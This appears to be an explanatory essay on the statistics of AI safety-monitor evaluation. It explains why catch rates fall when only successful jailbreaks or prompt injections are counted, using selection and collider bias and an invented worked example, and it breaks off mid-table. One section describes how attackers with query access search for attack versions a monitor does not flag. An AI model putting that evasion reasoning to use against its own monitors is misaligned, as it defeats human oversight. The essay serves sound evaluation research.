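# Why safety monitors can look worse on the attacks that succeed

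## Monitors, attacks and three meanings of success

A safety monitor checks an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags anything that looks dangerous. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. To test a monitor, researchers collect attacks, run the monitor on them and count how many it flags. A monitor can look much worse on attacks that succeeded than on all attempted attacks, and among the successful attacks, the most damaging can get the lowest scores. This pattern can come from the monitor itself or from how the attacks were collected, and telling which requires some statistics and careful wording.

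### What a monitor does

Two layers usually stand between an attacker and a harmful result. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes them as the model's own safety training, which leads it to refuse, and an external classifier that reads the traffic and can block it. The *target model* is the model that an attacker tries to misuse, and it can stop an attack without a monitor. An *attempt* is any attack that someone tried, whether or not it achieved anything. Some attempts are jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around the refusal training. Others are prompt injections, which hide an instruction in material that the model reads as it works, such as an email or a web page.

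Some monitors are language models that assess requests. Others are activation probes, small classifiers that run on the target model's internal state while it processes a request, so they need very little compute. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put such probes into the public versions of its Gemini models. When the target model is an agent, acting through tools such as email or a code editor, a monitor can check each action as well as the text.

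However it is built, a monitor usually produces a number, the *score*, and a higher score means more suspicion. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, the score runs from 1 to 10 and is an average over several readings of the same material. The operator chooses a *threshold*, and anything that scores at or above it is flagged. Flagged material may be blocked, or sent to a human reviewer or a second, more expensive monitor.

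Three rates describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold:

- The *catch rate* is the share of a stated group of attacks that the monitor flags. Statisticians call it recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate.
- The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the rest of that group.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags by mistake.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate limits how low an operator can set the threshold, and researchers often fix that rate first and then measure the catch rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 benign chat prompts. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would have 10,000 false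 alarms a day. Working systems can flag a much smaller share. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor built at Anthropic flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges per million, including those it was right to flag.

The catch rate is calculated only from attacks and the false positive rate only from harmless items, so neither depends on the proportion of attacks in the test. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) relies on this property to compare detectors across datasets. It is also why Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common measure that does depend on that proportion. But the catch rate can still change a great deal if the mix of attacks changes, so a claim such as "the monitor catches 80%" is incomplete unless it specifies which attacks were tested.

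A fourth measure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random case of one kind scores higher than a random case of another kind, with ties counting as half. Suppose three attacks score 9, 6 and 3, and three harmless requests score 5, 2 and 1. The attack scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance level, and a value below 0.5 means that harmless requests tend to score higher than attacks.

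With the threshold at 6, the same monitor catches two of the three attacks and raises no false alarms. To catch the third, the operator must lower the threshold to 3, which also flags one in three harmless requests. The AUROC is 0.89 whichever threshold the operator chooses, so it cannot stand in for a catch rate. In practice, the AUROC and the catch rate can differ widely. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, reports an AUROC of 0.96 for a monitor that caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold meant to hold false positives to 5%.

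An AUROC can compare groups other than attacks and harmless requests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares requests that a model refused with requests that it answered, separately for harmful and harmless requests. One can also compare severe attacks with mild ones, in which case an AUROC below 0.5 would mean that the severe attacks tend to look less suspicious than the mild ones.

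### Intent, severity and harm that occurred

The word "harmful" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a score that tracks one of them may provide little information about the others.

A request has *harmful intent* if it asks for help with something the person should not be doing, regardless of how a model replies. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with success, which depends on the target model, how it generates its answer and the judge who labels the result. Many monitors learn only from intent labels, which mark requests as safe or unsafe without recording how a target model responded.

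*Severity* is how much damage an attack would do if it worked. A request for help in shutting down a power grid is more severe than a request for an insulting poem, even when the model refuses both. Biswas instead uses the word for how confident a detector was that a missed attack was harmless, which describes the detector's mistake rather than the attack.

*Harm that occurred* means that a harmful event took place. Pramod and colleagues point out that an attacker's message is never the harm in itself, since the agent still has to act on it. In their example, an agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker only at message 68. Even then, no real person has lost a password, because a language model simulated the tools. Such a test measures a stand-in for harm, namely whether the target model gave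 an answer or took an action that would have served the attacker.

How close a successful test attack comes to causing real damage depends on the domain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published alongside the model, treats a single answer that gets past one layer of defence as a limited concern in biology and chemistry. OpenAI reasons that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps before causing severe harm. A high-severity attack can therefore succeed in a test and still be several steps short of harming anyone.

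### Three ways for an attack to get through

"Successful attack" is just as slippery, and here the choice of meaning feeds straight into the catch rate.

An attack succeeds in the narrowest sense, and is a *working attack*, if it achieves its aim against the target model with no monitor in place. OpenAI measures jailbreaks this way, running them against the model without its production safeguards. Biswas points out that when a detector misses a prompt labelled as an attack, this shows only that the detector's output differs from the label, until someone shows that the attack works on a model. Biswas therefore ran prompt injections, including those the detectors had missed, against two live models with no other defence in place.

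Whether an attack succeeds depends on the model and on how successes are counted. When Luo and colleagues put the same 100 disguised harmful requests to three models, 27 worked on Llama, 70 on Mistral and 10 on Qwen. Karne draws eight answers to each request and counts the request as answered if at least one of them complies. This gives at least as many successes as a single draw would.

Under a stricter definition, an attack succeeds only if it works on the target model and the monitor fails to flag it. This *undetected working attack* is success from the attacker's point of view, and some datasets call it end-to-end success. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) used this definition to score a public contest in which participants tried to make an email assistant send a message without permission. The released data also include a larger set of attacks that triggered the assistant,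 whether or not a defence detected them.

With this second meaning the catch rate stops being a measurement. Write *F* for "the monitor flags the attack" and *W* for "the attack works on the target model". Then:

- the catch rate among all attempts is P(*F*);
- the catch rate among working attacks is P(*F* | *W*), the probability of a flag given that the attack works;
- the catch rate among undetected working attacks is P(*F* | *W* and not *F*), which is 0.

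A monitor scores zero on this group by definition, because the group excludes every attack that the monitor flagged. This is true however good the monitor is, but a better monitor leaves fewer attacks in the group. A different monitor can score above zero on the same attacks, although the set no longer contains any that the first monitor could recognise.

Under the third, looser meaning, an attack has got through if it appears in a record of known cases, such as an incident database, a company's abuse reports or CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. Abdelnabi and colleagues cite a CVE entry for a prompt injection delivered by email against a Microsoft product. An attack enters a record only if someone notices it, recognises it and reports it. Flagged attacks will be over-represented if the monitor is what drew attention to them, but the record may instead consist mostly of attacks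 that monitors missed and victims discovered. Without knowing how cases came to be recorded, one cannot tell whether the catch rate in the record is above or below the catch rate among all attempts.

### One thousand invented attempts

An invented example illustrates the difference between these groups. Attackers make 1,000 attempts against one target model. Half are severe and half are mild. Half of the attempts at each severity level are obvious, meaning their wording reveals the aim, and the other half are disguised. Severity and disguise are therefore unrelated, and each of the four combinations has 250 attempts.

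The example uses a crude monitor that gives every obvious attempt the same high score and every disguised attempt the same low score, regardless of severity. The threshold lies between the two scores, so the monitor flags all of the obvious attempts and none of the disguised ones. It catches 500 of the 1,000 attempts and 250 of the 500 severe ones, or 50% in both cases.

The target model also refuses some attempts on its own, obvious requests more often than disguised ones and severe requests more often than mild ones. To find out which attempts work, the experimenters run all 1,000 with the monitor switched off.

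| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Flagged | Working | Working and flagged | Working and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, mild | 250 | 250 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Obvious, severe | 250 | 250 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Disguised, mild | 250 | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Disguised, severe | 250 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 360 | 110 | 250 |

The role of wording in the example has some empirical support. Karne rewrote 647 harmful requests at several levels of bluntness while keeping the aim the same. The target model answered 340 of them in their indirect form and 12 in their blunt form, and all the monitors flagged more of the blunt versions. Real monitors do not split as cleanly as those in the example, and the example simply assumes that severity affects refusal.

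Now suppose that the experimenters report the monitor's catch rate, and that they have to decide which attacks to count.

| Group | All attempts | Working attacks | Undetected working attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All severities | 50% (500 of 1,000) | 31% (110 of 360) | 0% (0 of 250) |
| Mild | 50% (250 of 500) | 40% (100 of 250) | 0% (0 of 150) |
| Severe | 50% (250 of 500) | 9% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 100) |

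The last column is zero for the reason already given. The middle column is odd because the monitor's catch rate drops from 50% to 31% among working attacks, and to 9% among severe working attacks, less than a quarter of the rate for mild ones. The AUROC also drops, from 0.50 across all 1,000 attempts to 0.35 among working attacks. In the full set, a randomly chosen severe attempt and a randomly chosen mild one are equally likely to have the higher score. Among working attacks, the severe one scores higher about 5% of the time and ties about 58% of the time.

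This monitor's scores don't depend on severity, and it flags exactly half of both the severe and the mild attempts. But someone who saw only the 360 working attacks might reasonably conclude that it is especially likely to miss the most dangerous requests.

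## Why the catch rate falls when only successes are counted

In the invented example, the monitor catches 50% of all attempts but only 31% of working attacks. A short formula gives the size of this drop for any monitor and any way of selecting attacks. The formula is useful because some published tests count only successes. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which presents a defence against jailbreaks, reports one of its miss rates only for confirmed jailbreaks. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) reports that a guardrail, meaning a monitor that can block, intercepted 682 (39%) of 1,729 attacks that had originally succeeded. The guardrail's catch rate among all attempted attacks could be higher, lower, or the same.

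### The formula

Let *F* be 1 if the monitor flags an attempt and 0 if it does not. Let *Y* be 1 if the attempt belongs to the selected group and 0 if it does not. In the example the selected group is the working attacks, so *Y* = 1 means that the attempt works with the monitor off. The *selection gap* is the catch rate among the selected attempts minus the catch rate among all attempts. Writing E for an average over all attempts, the gap is

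P(*F* = 1 | *Y* = 1) − P(*F* = 1) = E(*FY*) / E(*Y*) − E(*F*)

= (E(*FY*) − E(*F*) × E(*Y*)) / E(*Y*) = Cov(*F*, *Y*) / P(*Y* = 1).

Because *F* and *Y* are always 0 or 1, E(*F*) is the share of attempts that the monitor flags, E(*Y*) is the share in the selected group, and E(*FY*) is the share that are both flagged and in the selected group. The covariance, Cov(*F*, *Y*), is E(*FY*) minus what E(*FY*) would be if flagging and selection were unrelated.

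In the example, the monitor flags 50% of attempts, and 36% of attempts succeed. If the two were unrelated, 18% of attempts would be flagged and also succeed. The actual figure is 11%, so the covariance is 0.11 − 0.50 × 0.36 = −0.07. Dividing by 0.36 gives −0.19, so the catch rate falls by 19 percentage points, from 50% of all attempts to 31% of successful ones.

The catch rate is lower among working attacks exactly when flagged attempts work less often than missed ones, so comparing those two success rates is another way to check for a gap. In the example, 22% of flagged attempts work, compared with 50% of missed ones. Biswas found hardly any difference for two production detectors of prompt injections. Of the attacks they caught, 37% to 46% worked, compared with 39% to 44% of those they confidently passed. Counting only working attacks would therefore have changed those detectors' catch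 rates very little.

Counting only working attacks can change which of two monitors looks better, because the catch rate can fall more for one than for the other even when both face the same attacks. Suppose a second monitor flagged a random 40% of each kind of attempt in the example. It would catch 40% of all attempts, which is worse than the original monitor's 50%, and 40% of working attacks, which is better than the original's 31%.

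The formula needs no causal assumption. It would hold, for example, if *Y* = 1 meant that someone made the attempt on a Tuesday. So it gives the exact size of a gap but does not explain why flagging and success are related.

### The same problem in surveys

Survey statisticians have long dealt with a version of this problem. If the people who don't answer a survey differ from those who do, the average among respondents is wrong for the population. Counting only working attacks leaves out failed attempts in the same way that averaging only the respondents leaves out the people who didn't answer.

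*Working with Response Probabilities* (Bethlehem, 2020) gives an approximate formula for the bias in a survey where each person has some probability of responding. The bias equals the correlation between that probability and the quantity of interest, multiplied by the standard deviation of each and divided by the average probability of responding. It disappears if everyone is equally likely to respond, or if the probability of responding is uncorrelated with what the survey measures. Probabilities suit attacks as well, since the same jailbreak can fail on one try and work on the next.

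The lower the response rate, the larger the bias can be. Bethlehem calculates that with a 60% response rate, the bias can be at most 0.816 standard deviations of the quantity being measured. For a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to complete, the limit is 8.619 standard deviations, more than ten times as large.

For a monitor, the success rate of attacks corresponds to the response rate. If a monitor misses 10% of all attempts and 60% of attempts work, it must catch at least 83% of the working attacks, even if every attack it misses works. If only 10% of attempts work, it might catch none of the working ones. The gap between the catch rate on all attempts and the catch rate on successful ones can therefore be largest when the target model already refuses nearly everything.

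Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the exact formula and describes it as a trivial variation on an identity that Hartley and Ross used in 1954. Meng then rewrites the gap as a product of three factors:

- the correlation between *F* and *Y*;
- the square root of (1 − *f*)/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of attempts selected;
- the standard deviation of *F*.

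In the example, the three factors are −0.29, 1.33 and 0.50, and their product is again −0.19. The product depends on the fraction of attempts selected, not the number. Collecting more working attacks in the same way therefore makes the estimate more precise but no closer to the catch rate among all attempts.

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a correlation of only about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, 2.3 million responses, from 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400.

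Meng adds that the formula is useful only if the recorded values can be trusted. In attack data, the value in doubt is often whether the attack succeeded, which a judge has to decide. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) considers a judge that wrongly labels 1% of failures as successes. If an attacker makes 50 tries at each goal and the judge's errors are independent, about 39.5% of goals will count as achieved even if no attack worked. The formula would then give the gap for attacks labelled successful, which may be quite different from the gap for attacks that worked.

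*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out that nobody can estimate Meng's correlation from the respondents alone. Similarly, researchers who discard failed attacks can still calculate a catch rate, but they cannot tell how far it is from the catch rate among all attempted attacks.

### Shared cues, blocking and search

Explaining a gap requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. At least three such graphs would produce a lower catch rate among successful attacks. They imply different results when an experimenter stops the monitor from blocking (while still recording its scores) or replaces the target model.

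The monitor and the target model may respond to the same cues. In this graph, one arrow runs from a request's wording to the flag and another from the wording to success, with no arrow between the flag and success. In the example, obvious wording raises the monitor's score and also makes the target model refuse, so the attempts that get past the refusal training are mostly ones the monitor misses. Karne's rewriting experiment fits this graph, since blunter wording led to more refusals and more flags.

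If shared cues are the only cause, stopping the monitor from blocking doesn't change the gap, because the monitor had no influence on which attacks worked. Replacing the target model can change the gap greatly. In the example, the gap would be zero if the model refused obvious and disguised requests equally often. It would also be zero if the model refused nothing, because every attempt would then succeed.

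The catch rate can even be higher among successes if the features that help an attack succeed also trigger the monitor. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of monitoring systems, found that specialised jailbreak detectors respond more to the form of an attack than to harmful intent. One of them, Lakera Guard, flagged 95.3% of jailbreaks but also 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. If that style is what gets a harmful request past the target model, such a detector will tend to flag the attempts that work, and its catch rate will be higher among successes than among all attempts. *BELLS-O* did not test this, but there is no general reason for the catch rate to be lower among successes.

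The catch rate may also fall because the monitor stops some of the attacks it flags. If it blocks everything it flags, the only attacks that succeed are those it missed, so the catch rate among successes is zero. Less effective blocking lowers the rate by less. In the example, if blocking stopped four in five of the flagged attacks that would otherwise have worked, 22 flagged attacks would succeed alongside the 250 undetected ones, for a catch rate of 8%. A monitor that only sends a report to a human reviewer after the event does not have this effect.

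Stopping the monitor from blocking removes this part of the gap. In the example, the catch rate among successes would return from 0% to 31%, and the remaining 19 points would be due to shared cues. Replacing the target model would not change the catch rate among successes if the monitor still blocked everything it flagged. Even if the new model never refused, the 500 disguised attempts would succeed and the monitor would block the 500 obvious ones, so the rate would still be zero.

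Finally, attackers may have searched for attacks that score low before anyone collected them. An attacker who can query the monitor, or a copy of it, can try many versions of a request and use one that it does not flag. The score then affects which version the attacker uses, and therefore which attacks end up in the data.

A modest amount of searching can greatly lower the catch rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that an event with a 1% chance on each try will happen at least once in 90 independent tries about 60% of the time, and in 400 tries about 98% of the time. If 100 attackers each write 90 versions of a request, and a monitor flags 99% of versions, about 60 attackers will find a version that escapes. If they use it, and the other 40 use one that the monitor flags, the monitor catches 99% of the versions written but 40% of the attacks used. Versions of one request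 resemble each other, so the tries would not be independent, and an attacker who can see the monitor's scores could search more efficiently.

If the catch rate is low because attackers searched for versions the monitor misses, the collected attacks will still score low after testers turn off blocking or replace the target model. Replacing the monitor is a more revealing test, because a new monitor should catch more of these attacks unless it has the same blind spots. Testers could also collect new attacks from people who have no access to the monitor. But the catch rate will be low even among all recorded attempts if the discarded versions never leave the attacker's computer, because testers then see only the versions that survived the search.

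These causes can combine. For example, a contest that lets entrants retry and credits only undetected successes involves both blocking and search, and shared cues may widen the gap.

### A measured gap without a known cause

In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) derive the same formula for a different kind of test. They study whether the reasoning a language model writes before its answer is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects the computation that produces the answer. Some researchers have run such analyses only on questions the model answered correctly, and Pan and Pan measured how much that restriction changes the result.

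Pan and Pan generated arithmetic problems in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Each model solved the original problem and, separately, a version with one intermediate value changed. The model passed the faithfulness test for that problem if it answered the changed version correctly. A program calculated the correct answers, so they could also score the problems that the model had originally got wrong, which is equivalent to keeping the failed attacks.

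In the main run, the model GLM-5.3 answered 515 of 1,000 original problems correctly and passed the faithfulness test on 507. It did both on 299. The pass rate was therefore 50.7% overall and 58.1% among correctly answered problems, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 10.4). The formula gives the same result: (0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 = 0.074. Selection makes the score look better here, the opposite of its effect in the monitor example. Three other models that made some mistakes also had positive gaps, of 1.6 to 6.0 points, but the two smallest could easily be due to chance.

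Difficulty is one plausible explanation. A model may be more likely to fail both versions of a hard problem, so keeping only correct answers would leave the easier problems, on which the pass rate is higher. Pan and Pan measured difficulty by the number of editable steps in a problem and grouped the problems by that number. They then split the covariance into a part from differences between the groups and a part from within them. The differences between groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points.

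Pan and Pan call the 42.8% share descriptive and do not claim that difficulty caused that much of the gap. Another measure, based on how far the edit moved the correct answer, accounted for only 26.6% of the gap on the same data. The number of steps also did not track difficulty very well. Problems with 11 steps, the most in the set, had a 55% pass rate, while those with three to eight steps had pass rates between 32% and 43%.

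In the monitor example, the share of the 19-point drop that an analyst can explain depends on how they group the attempts. Grouping by wording explains 100% of the drop, because the monitor treats attempts with the same kind of wording alike. Grouping by severity explains 0%, because the monitor catches half of the attempts at each severity level. An analyst whose data recorded severity but not wording would find no explanation for the drop.

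Pan and Pan also examined a more specific theory, that a model sometimes reaches the right answer through a shortcut that bypasses its written reasoning. The simplest version correctly predicts a positive gap, but for GLM-5.3 it predicts 47.7 points, more than six times the actual figure. Their detector found no shortcuts in the main runs, although it could miss a model that used a correct hint without mentioning it. The tasks were all arithmetic, so I would not expect monitors to show gaps of the same size.

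### Changes that resemble a selection gap

A lower *base rate*, the proportion of attacks in the traffic, makes flags less reliable but does not by itself reduce the catch rate. Suppose the traffic in the example also contains 10,000 harmless requests, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. With all 1,000 attempts present, 500 of the monitor's 600 flags are attacks, or 83%. If only a random 360 of the attempts remain, about 180 of 280 flags are attacks, or 64%, but the catch rate is still 50%. The monitor catches only 31% of the 360 working attacks in the example because they are not a random sample of the attempts.

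A threshold that is too high lowers the catch rate among all attempts as well as among working attacks. Comparing the two groups at the same threshold therefore distinguishes a selection gap from a poor threshold. Moving the threshold can hide a gap without removing its cause, because a monitor that flags everything or nothing catches the same share of both groups. Researchers who have the full scores can directly compare the score distributions of working and failed attacks. If the distributions are the same, there is no gap at any threshold.

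*Simpson's paradox* occurs when a trend that holds within every group reverses once the groups are combined. In the example, the catch rate stays the same within each wording group and falls overall only because obvious attempts go from 50% of all attempts to 31% of working attacks, so this is not Simpson's paradox. A true reversal would occur if, with the same change in the mix, selecting working attacks raised the catch rate from 90% to 95% for obvious attempts and from 10% to 15% for disguised ones. The overall catch rate would still fall, from 50% to 39%.

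The catch rate can also fall even when success is not a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes. In the example, success is a collider because it depends on both wording and severity. But if severity had no effect on refusals, and the same 110 obvious and 250 disguised attempts succeeded, the catch rate would still drop from 50% to 31%.

Epidemiologists have described similar cases. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, include a graph in which a treatment affects an outcome and the outcome affects who enters the data. Selection is not a collider in this graph, but it can still bias an estimate of the treatment's effect. *Invited Commentary* (2017), an article on selection bias without colliders, notes that restricting a study by a factor that predicts the outcome can also bias its results under certain conditions, even when that factor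 is independent of the treatment.

A catch rate is a proportion, like the prevalence of a disease. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) note in *Collider scope* that researchers already accept that selection distorts prevalence estimates, but often assume that it has little effect on associations between variables. Collider bias can distort those associations, including any between an attack's severity and its score.

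## How selection can make severe attacks look less suspicious

The monitor in the invented example does not take severity into account, but it catches only 9% of severe working attacks, compared with 40% of mild ones. The gap is due to collider bias, which epidemiologists have known about for eighty years, mostly from hospital records.

### Berkson's hospital patients

*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) showed that two diseases that are unrelated in the population can be associated among hospital patients when both affect a person's chance of going to hospital.

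*The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) reproduces one of Berkson's examples, about diabetes and cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. In a population of 10 million, 3% of people have cholecystitis, whether or not they have diabetes. In the hospital sample, 4.9% of the 576 patients with diabetes have cholecystitis, compared with 3.3% of the 40,362 patients without diabetes. Someone with only the hospital records might think that one disease leads to the other.

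Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, argue that Berkson's example has the same causal structure as many other selection biases. In each case, the analyst looks only at people with one value of a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Suppose that a genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are otherwise unrelated. Among people with heart disease, those without the variant are more likely to smoke than those with it, because something else must have caused their disease. If the variant and smoking were the only possible causes, every patient without the variant would be a smoker.

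### Why a severe attack that works is usually disguised

In the monitor example, severity affects an attack's success but not its score, while wording affects both. Severity and score are unrelated among all attempts but correlated among the attacks that succeed.

The score has no effect on success here, because the experimenters ran every attempt with the monitor off. The bias can still arise because wording affects both the score and selection, which is enough under Hernán and colleagues' definition of the structure.

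The target model answers 40% of disguised severe requests but only 4% of obvious severe ones, so 100 of the 110 severe attacks that work (91%) are disguised. Obvious mild requests succeed more often than obvious severe ones, so only 60% of the mild attacks that work are disguised. Because the monitor gives disguised requests low scores, most of the severe attacks that work get low scores.

An experimenter could check this by making a request more severe while keeping its wording equally obvious. This monitor's score would stay the same. If a real monitor's score fell, it would have a weakness on severe requests that selection could not explain.

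A causal graph shows that selection can create an association, but not whether that association is positive or negative. Hernán and colleagues note that standard graphs do not represent interactions, in which the effect of one cause depends on the level of another. The interaction between severity and wording determines the direction of the association.

### An exact rule for flags and severity

The *odds* of a flag are the number of attempts the monitor flags divided by the number it misses. The *odds ratio* here is the odds for severe attempts divided by the odds for mild ones. It is 1 if the monitor catches the same share of both, and below 1 if it catches a smaller share of the severe ones.

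Let *p* be the selection probability, the chance that an attempt ends up in the data being analysed. It takes two subscripts. The first is 1 for attempts that the monitor flags and 0 for those it misses, and the second is 1 for severe attempts and 0 for mild ones. Then

odds ratio among selected attempts = odds ratio among all attempts × (*p*11 × *p*00) / (*p*10 × *p*01).

The proof uses the number of selected attempts of each kind, which is the number of attempts of that kind multiplied by their selection probability. Substituting these four products into the odds ratio for selected attempts splits it into two factors, one containing only the counts and the other only the selection probabilities. Jiang and Ding (2016) give a similar proof in *The Directions of Selection Bias* and describe the result as well known.

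In the example, the odds ratio among all attempts is 1. The selection probabilities are the success rates, which are 0.04 for flagged severe attempts, 0.6 for missed mild ones and 0.4 for the other two kinds. The odds ratio among working attacks is therefore (0.04 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.15.

The selection factor compares two ratios of success rates, one for severe attempts and one for mild attempts. Flagged severe attempts succeed a tenth as often as missed ones, and flagged mild attempts succeed two thirds as often as missed ones. Dividing a tenth by two thirds again gives 0.15. If the two ratios were equal, the factor would be 1 and selection would not change the odds ratio.

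The rule requires no assumption about causes, and it also holds when severity and flags are related from the start. Suppose that 375 of the 500 severe attempts were obvious, rather than 250. The monitor would then catch 75% of severe attempts and 50% of mild ones, which is an odds ratio of 3. With the same success rates as before, the odds ratio among working attacks would be 3 × 0.15 = 0.45. The monitor would catch 23% of the severe working attacks and 40% of the mild ones, so it would look worse at catching severe attacks even though it is better at catching them across all attempts.

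A less precise monitor would show a weaker association. If it flagged 90% of obvious attempts and 10% of disguised ones in the original example, it would catch 17% of severe working attacks and 42% of mild ones, giving an odds ratio of 0.29 instead of 0.15.

### Three gates with different results

A *gate* is whatever decides which attempts enter the data. The table compares the original gate with two others. All three receive the same 1,000 attempts, 250 of each kind, and let 360 through. The monitor still flags every obvious attempt and no disguised ones.

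| | Original gate | Two-filter gate | Extra-effort gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised mild attempts that pass | 150 | 160 | 120 |
| Disguised severe attempts that pass | 100 | 80 | 150 |
| Obvious mild attempts that pass | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Obvious severe attempts that pass | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Odds ratio among those that pass | 0.15 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Catch rate, all severities | 31% | 33% | 25% |
| Catch rate, mild | 40% | 33% | 8% |
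| Catch rate, severe | 9% | 33% | 35% |

The two-filter gate could arise if 36% of attempts failed for reasons unrelated to wording or severity and, among the rest, one filter stopped half of the obvious attempts while a second, independent filter stopped half of the severe ones. Severity and obvious wording both lower the chance of success, as they do at the original gate. But obvious wording halves that chance at either severity level, so selection creates no association between severity and flags.

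The catch rate still falls from 50% to 33%, because obvious attempts succeed less often than disguised ones. We therefore can't use the covariance formula for the catch rate to tell whether severe attacks will look less suspicious than mild ones.

At the extra-effort gate, severe attempts succeed more often than mild ones. This might happen if people with severe aims tried harder, and the extra effort helped obvious requests most. The severe attacks that pass then look more suspicious than the mild ones. Selection can therefore produce a negative association between severity and score, but it doesn't always.

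The association in Berkson's hospital example is also positive, although many accounts of the paradox describe a negative one. A person with neither disease had a 0.41% chance of being in the sample. Diabetes alone multiplied that chance by 1.39, and cholecystitis alone by 1.10. If these effects had multiplied, people with both diseases would have had a 0.62% chance. Their actual chance was 0.93%, 1.5 times as high, so the odds ratio among patients was 1.5.

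Errors in judging success can also change the association. Suppose a judge labels 90% of working attacks and 5% of failed ones as successes, regardless of their wording or severity. Among attacks labelled successful, the odds ratio for the original gate is 0.31 rather than 0.15, so the errors make the association look weaker. For the two-filter gate, it is 1.07 rather than 1, so the errors create a slight association where there was none. Nguyen and colleagues give general formulas for cases where, as here, selection depends on a consequence of the collider.

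### From flags to scores

A monitor that produces scores can show the same effect without any threshold. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues, 2023) extends the rule to continuous outcomes. Applied to monitors, its model assumes that scores are normally distributed at each severity level, with the same variance at every level. The logarithm of the selection probability is a sum of terms for severity, score and their product.

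Under these assumptions, selection changes the gap in average score between severe and mild attempts by the variance of the scores times the coefficient on the product. With a coefficient of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 2, the average score of severe attempts falls by 0.4 points relative to that of mild ones. With a coefficient of zero, both averages shift by the same amount, which is the continuous counterpart of the two-filter gate.

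Real selection may not follow this model. Gkatzionis and colleagues also simulated three other selection rules for an exposure with two levels, with 10 million cases in each dataset, and fitted their model to the data even though it was wrong. The fitted product term was still linearly related to the bias, but the product term in the rule that generated the data was not.

They also found that the odds ratio has an advantage over a simple ratio of catch rates, which can change even when the odds ratio does not. In the earlier example, the monitor catches 75% of severe attempts and 50% of mild ones. After the two-filter gate, it catches 60% of severe attacks and 33% of mild ones. The odds ratio is 3 both before and after the gate, but the ratio of catch rates rises from 1.5 to 1.8.

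### A limit on the sum of two traits

Obviousness and severity are both matters of degree, so a more realistic gate might combine them. Suppose the target model adds the two and refuses any request whose total is above a limit. Let obviousness, *X*, and severity, *Y*, be independent among all attempts, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

The sum *X* + *Y* and the difference *X* − *Y* are independent, and each has a variance of 2. The gate depends only on the sum, so keeping only low sums reduces the variance of the sum but leaves the variance of the difference at 2.

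The size of the reduction comes from a standard result on truncated normal distributions, which Elwert and Segarra (2020), in *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection*, use to study bias in estimates of causal effects. Let *c* be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to the share of attempts that pass. Let λ be the height of the normal curve at *c* divided by that share. The gate then removes a fraction ψ of the variance of the sum, where

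ψ = λ(λ − *c*).

The normal curve is symmetrical, so the fraction is the same whether the gate keeps the lowest 5% of sums or the highest 5%.

After selection, the variance of the sum is 2(1 − ψ). The covariance of *X* and *Y* is a quarter of the variance of the sum minus a quarter of the variance of the difference, or −ψ/2. The variance of each trait is a quarter of the two variances added together, or 1 − ψ/2. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

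correlation among the selected = −ψ / (2 − ψ).

If half of all attempts pass, *c* is 0, λ is 0.798 and ψ is 0.637. The correlation is −0.637 / 1.363 = −0.47.

If the traits already have a correlation of ρ, the variances of the sum and difference start at 2(1 + ρ) and 2(1 − ρ). The same steps give

correlation among the selected = ((1 + ρ)(1 − ψ) − (1 − ρ)) / ((1 + ρ)(1 − ψ) + (1 − ρ)).

| Share of attempts that pass | Variance of the sum that remains | Correlation if it was 0 | Correlation if it was +0.5 |
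|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71% | −0.17 | +0.36 |
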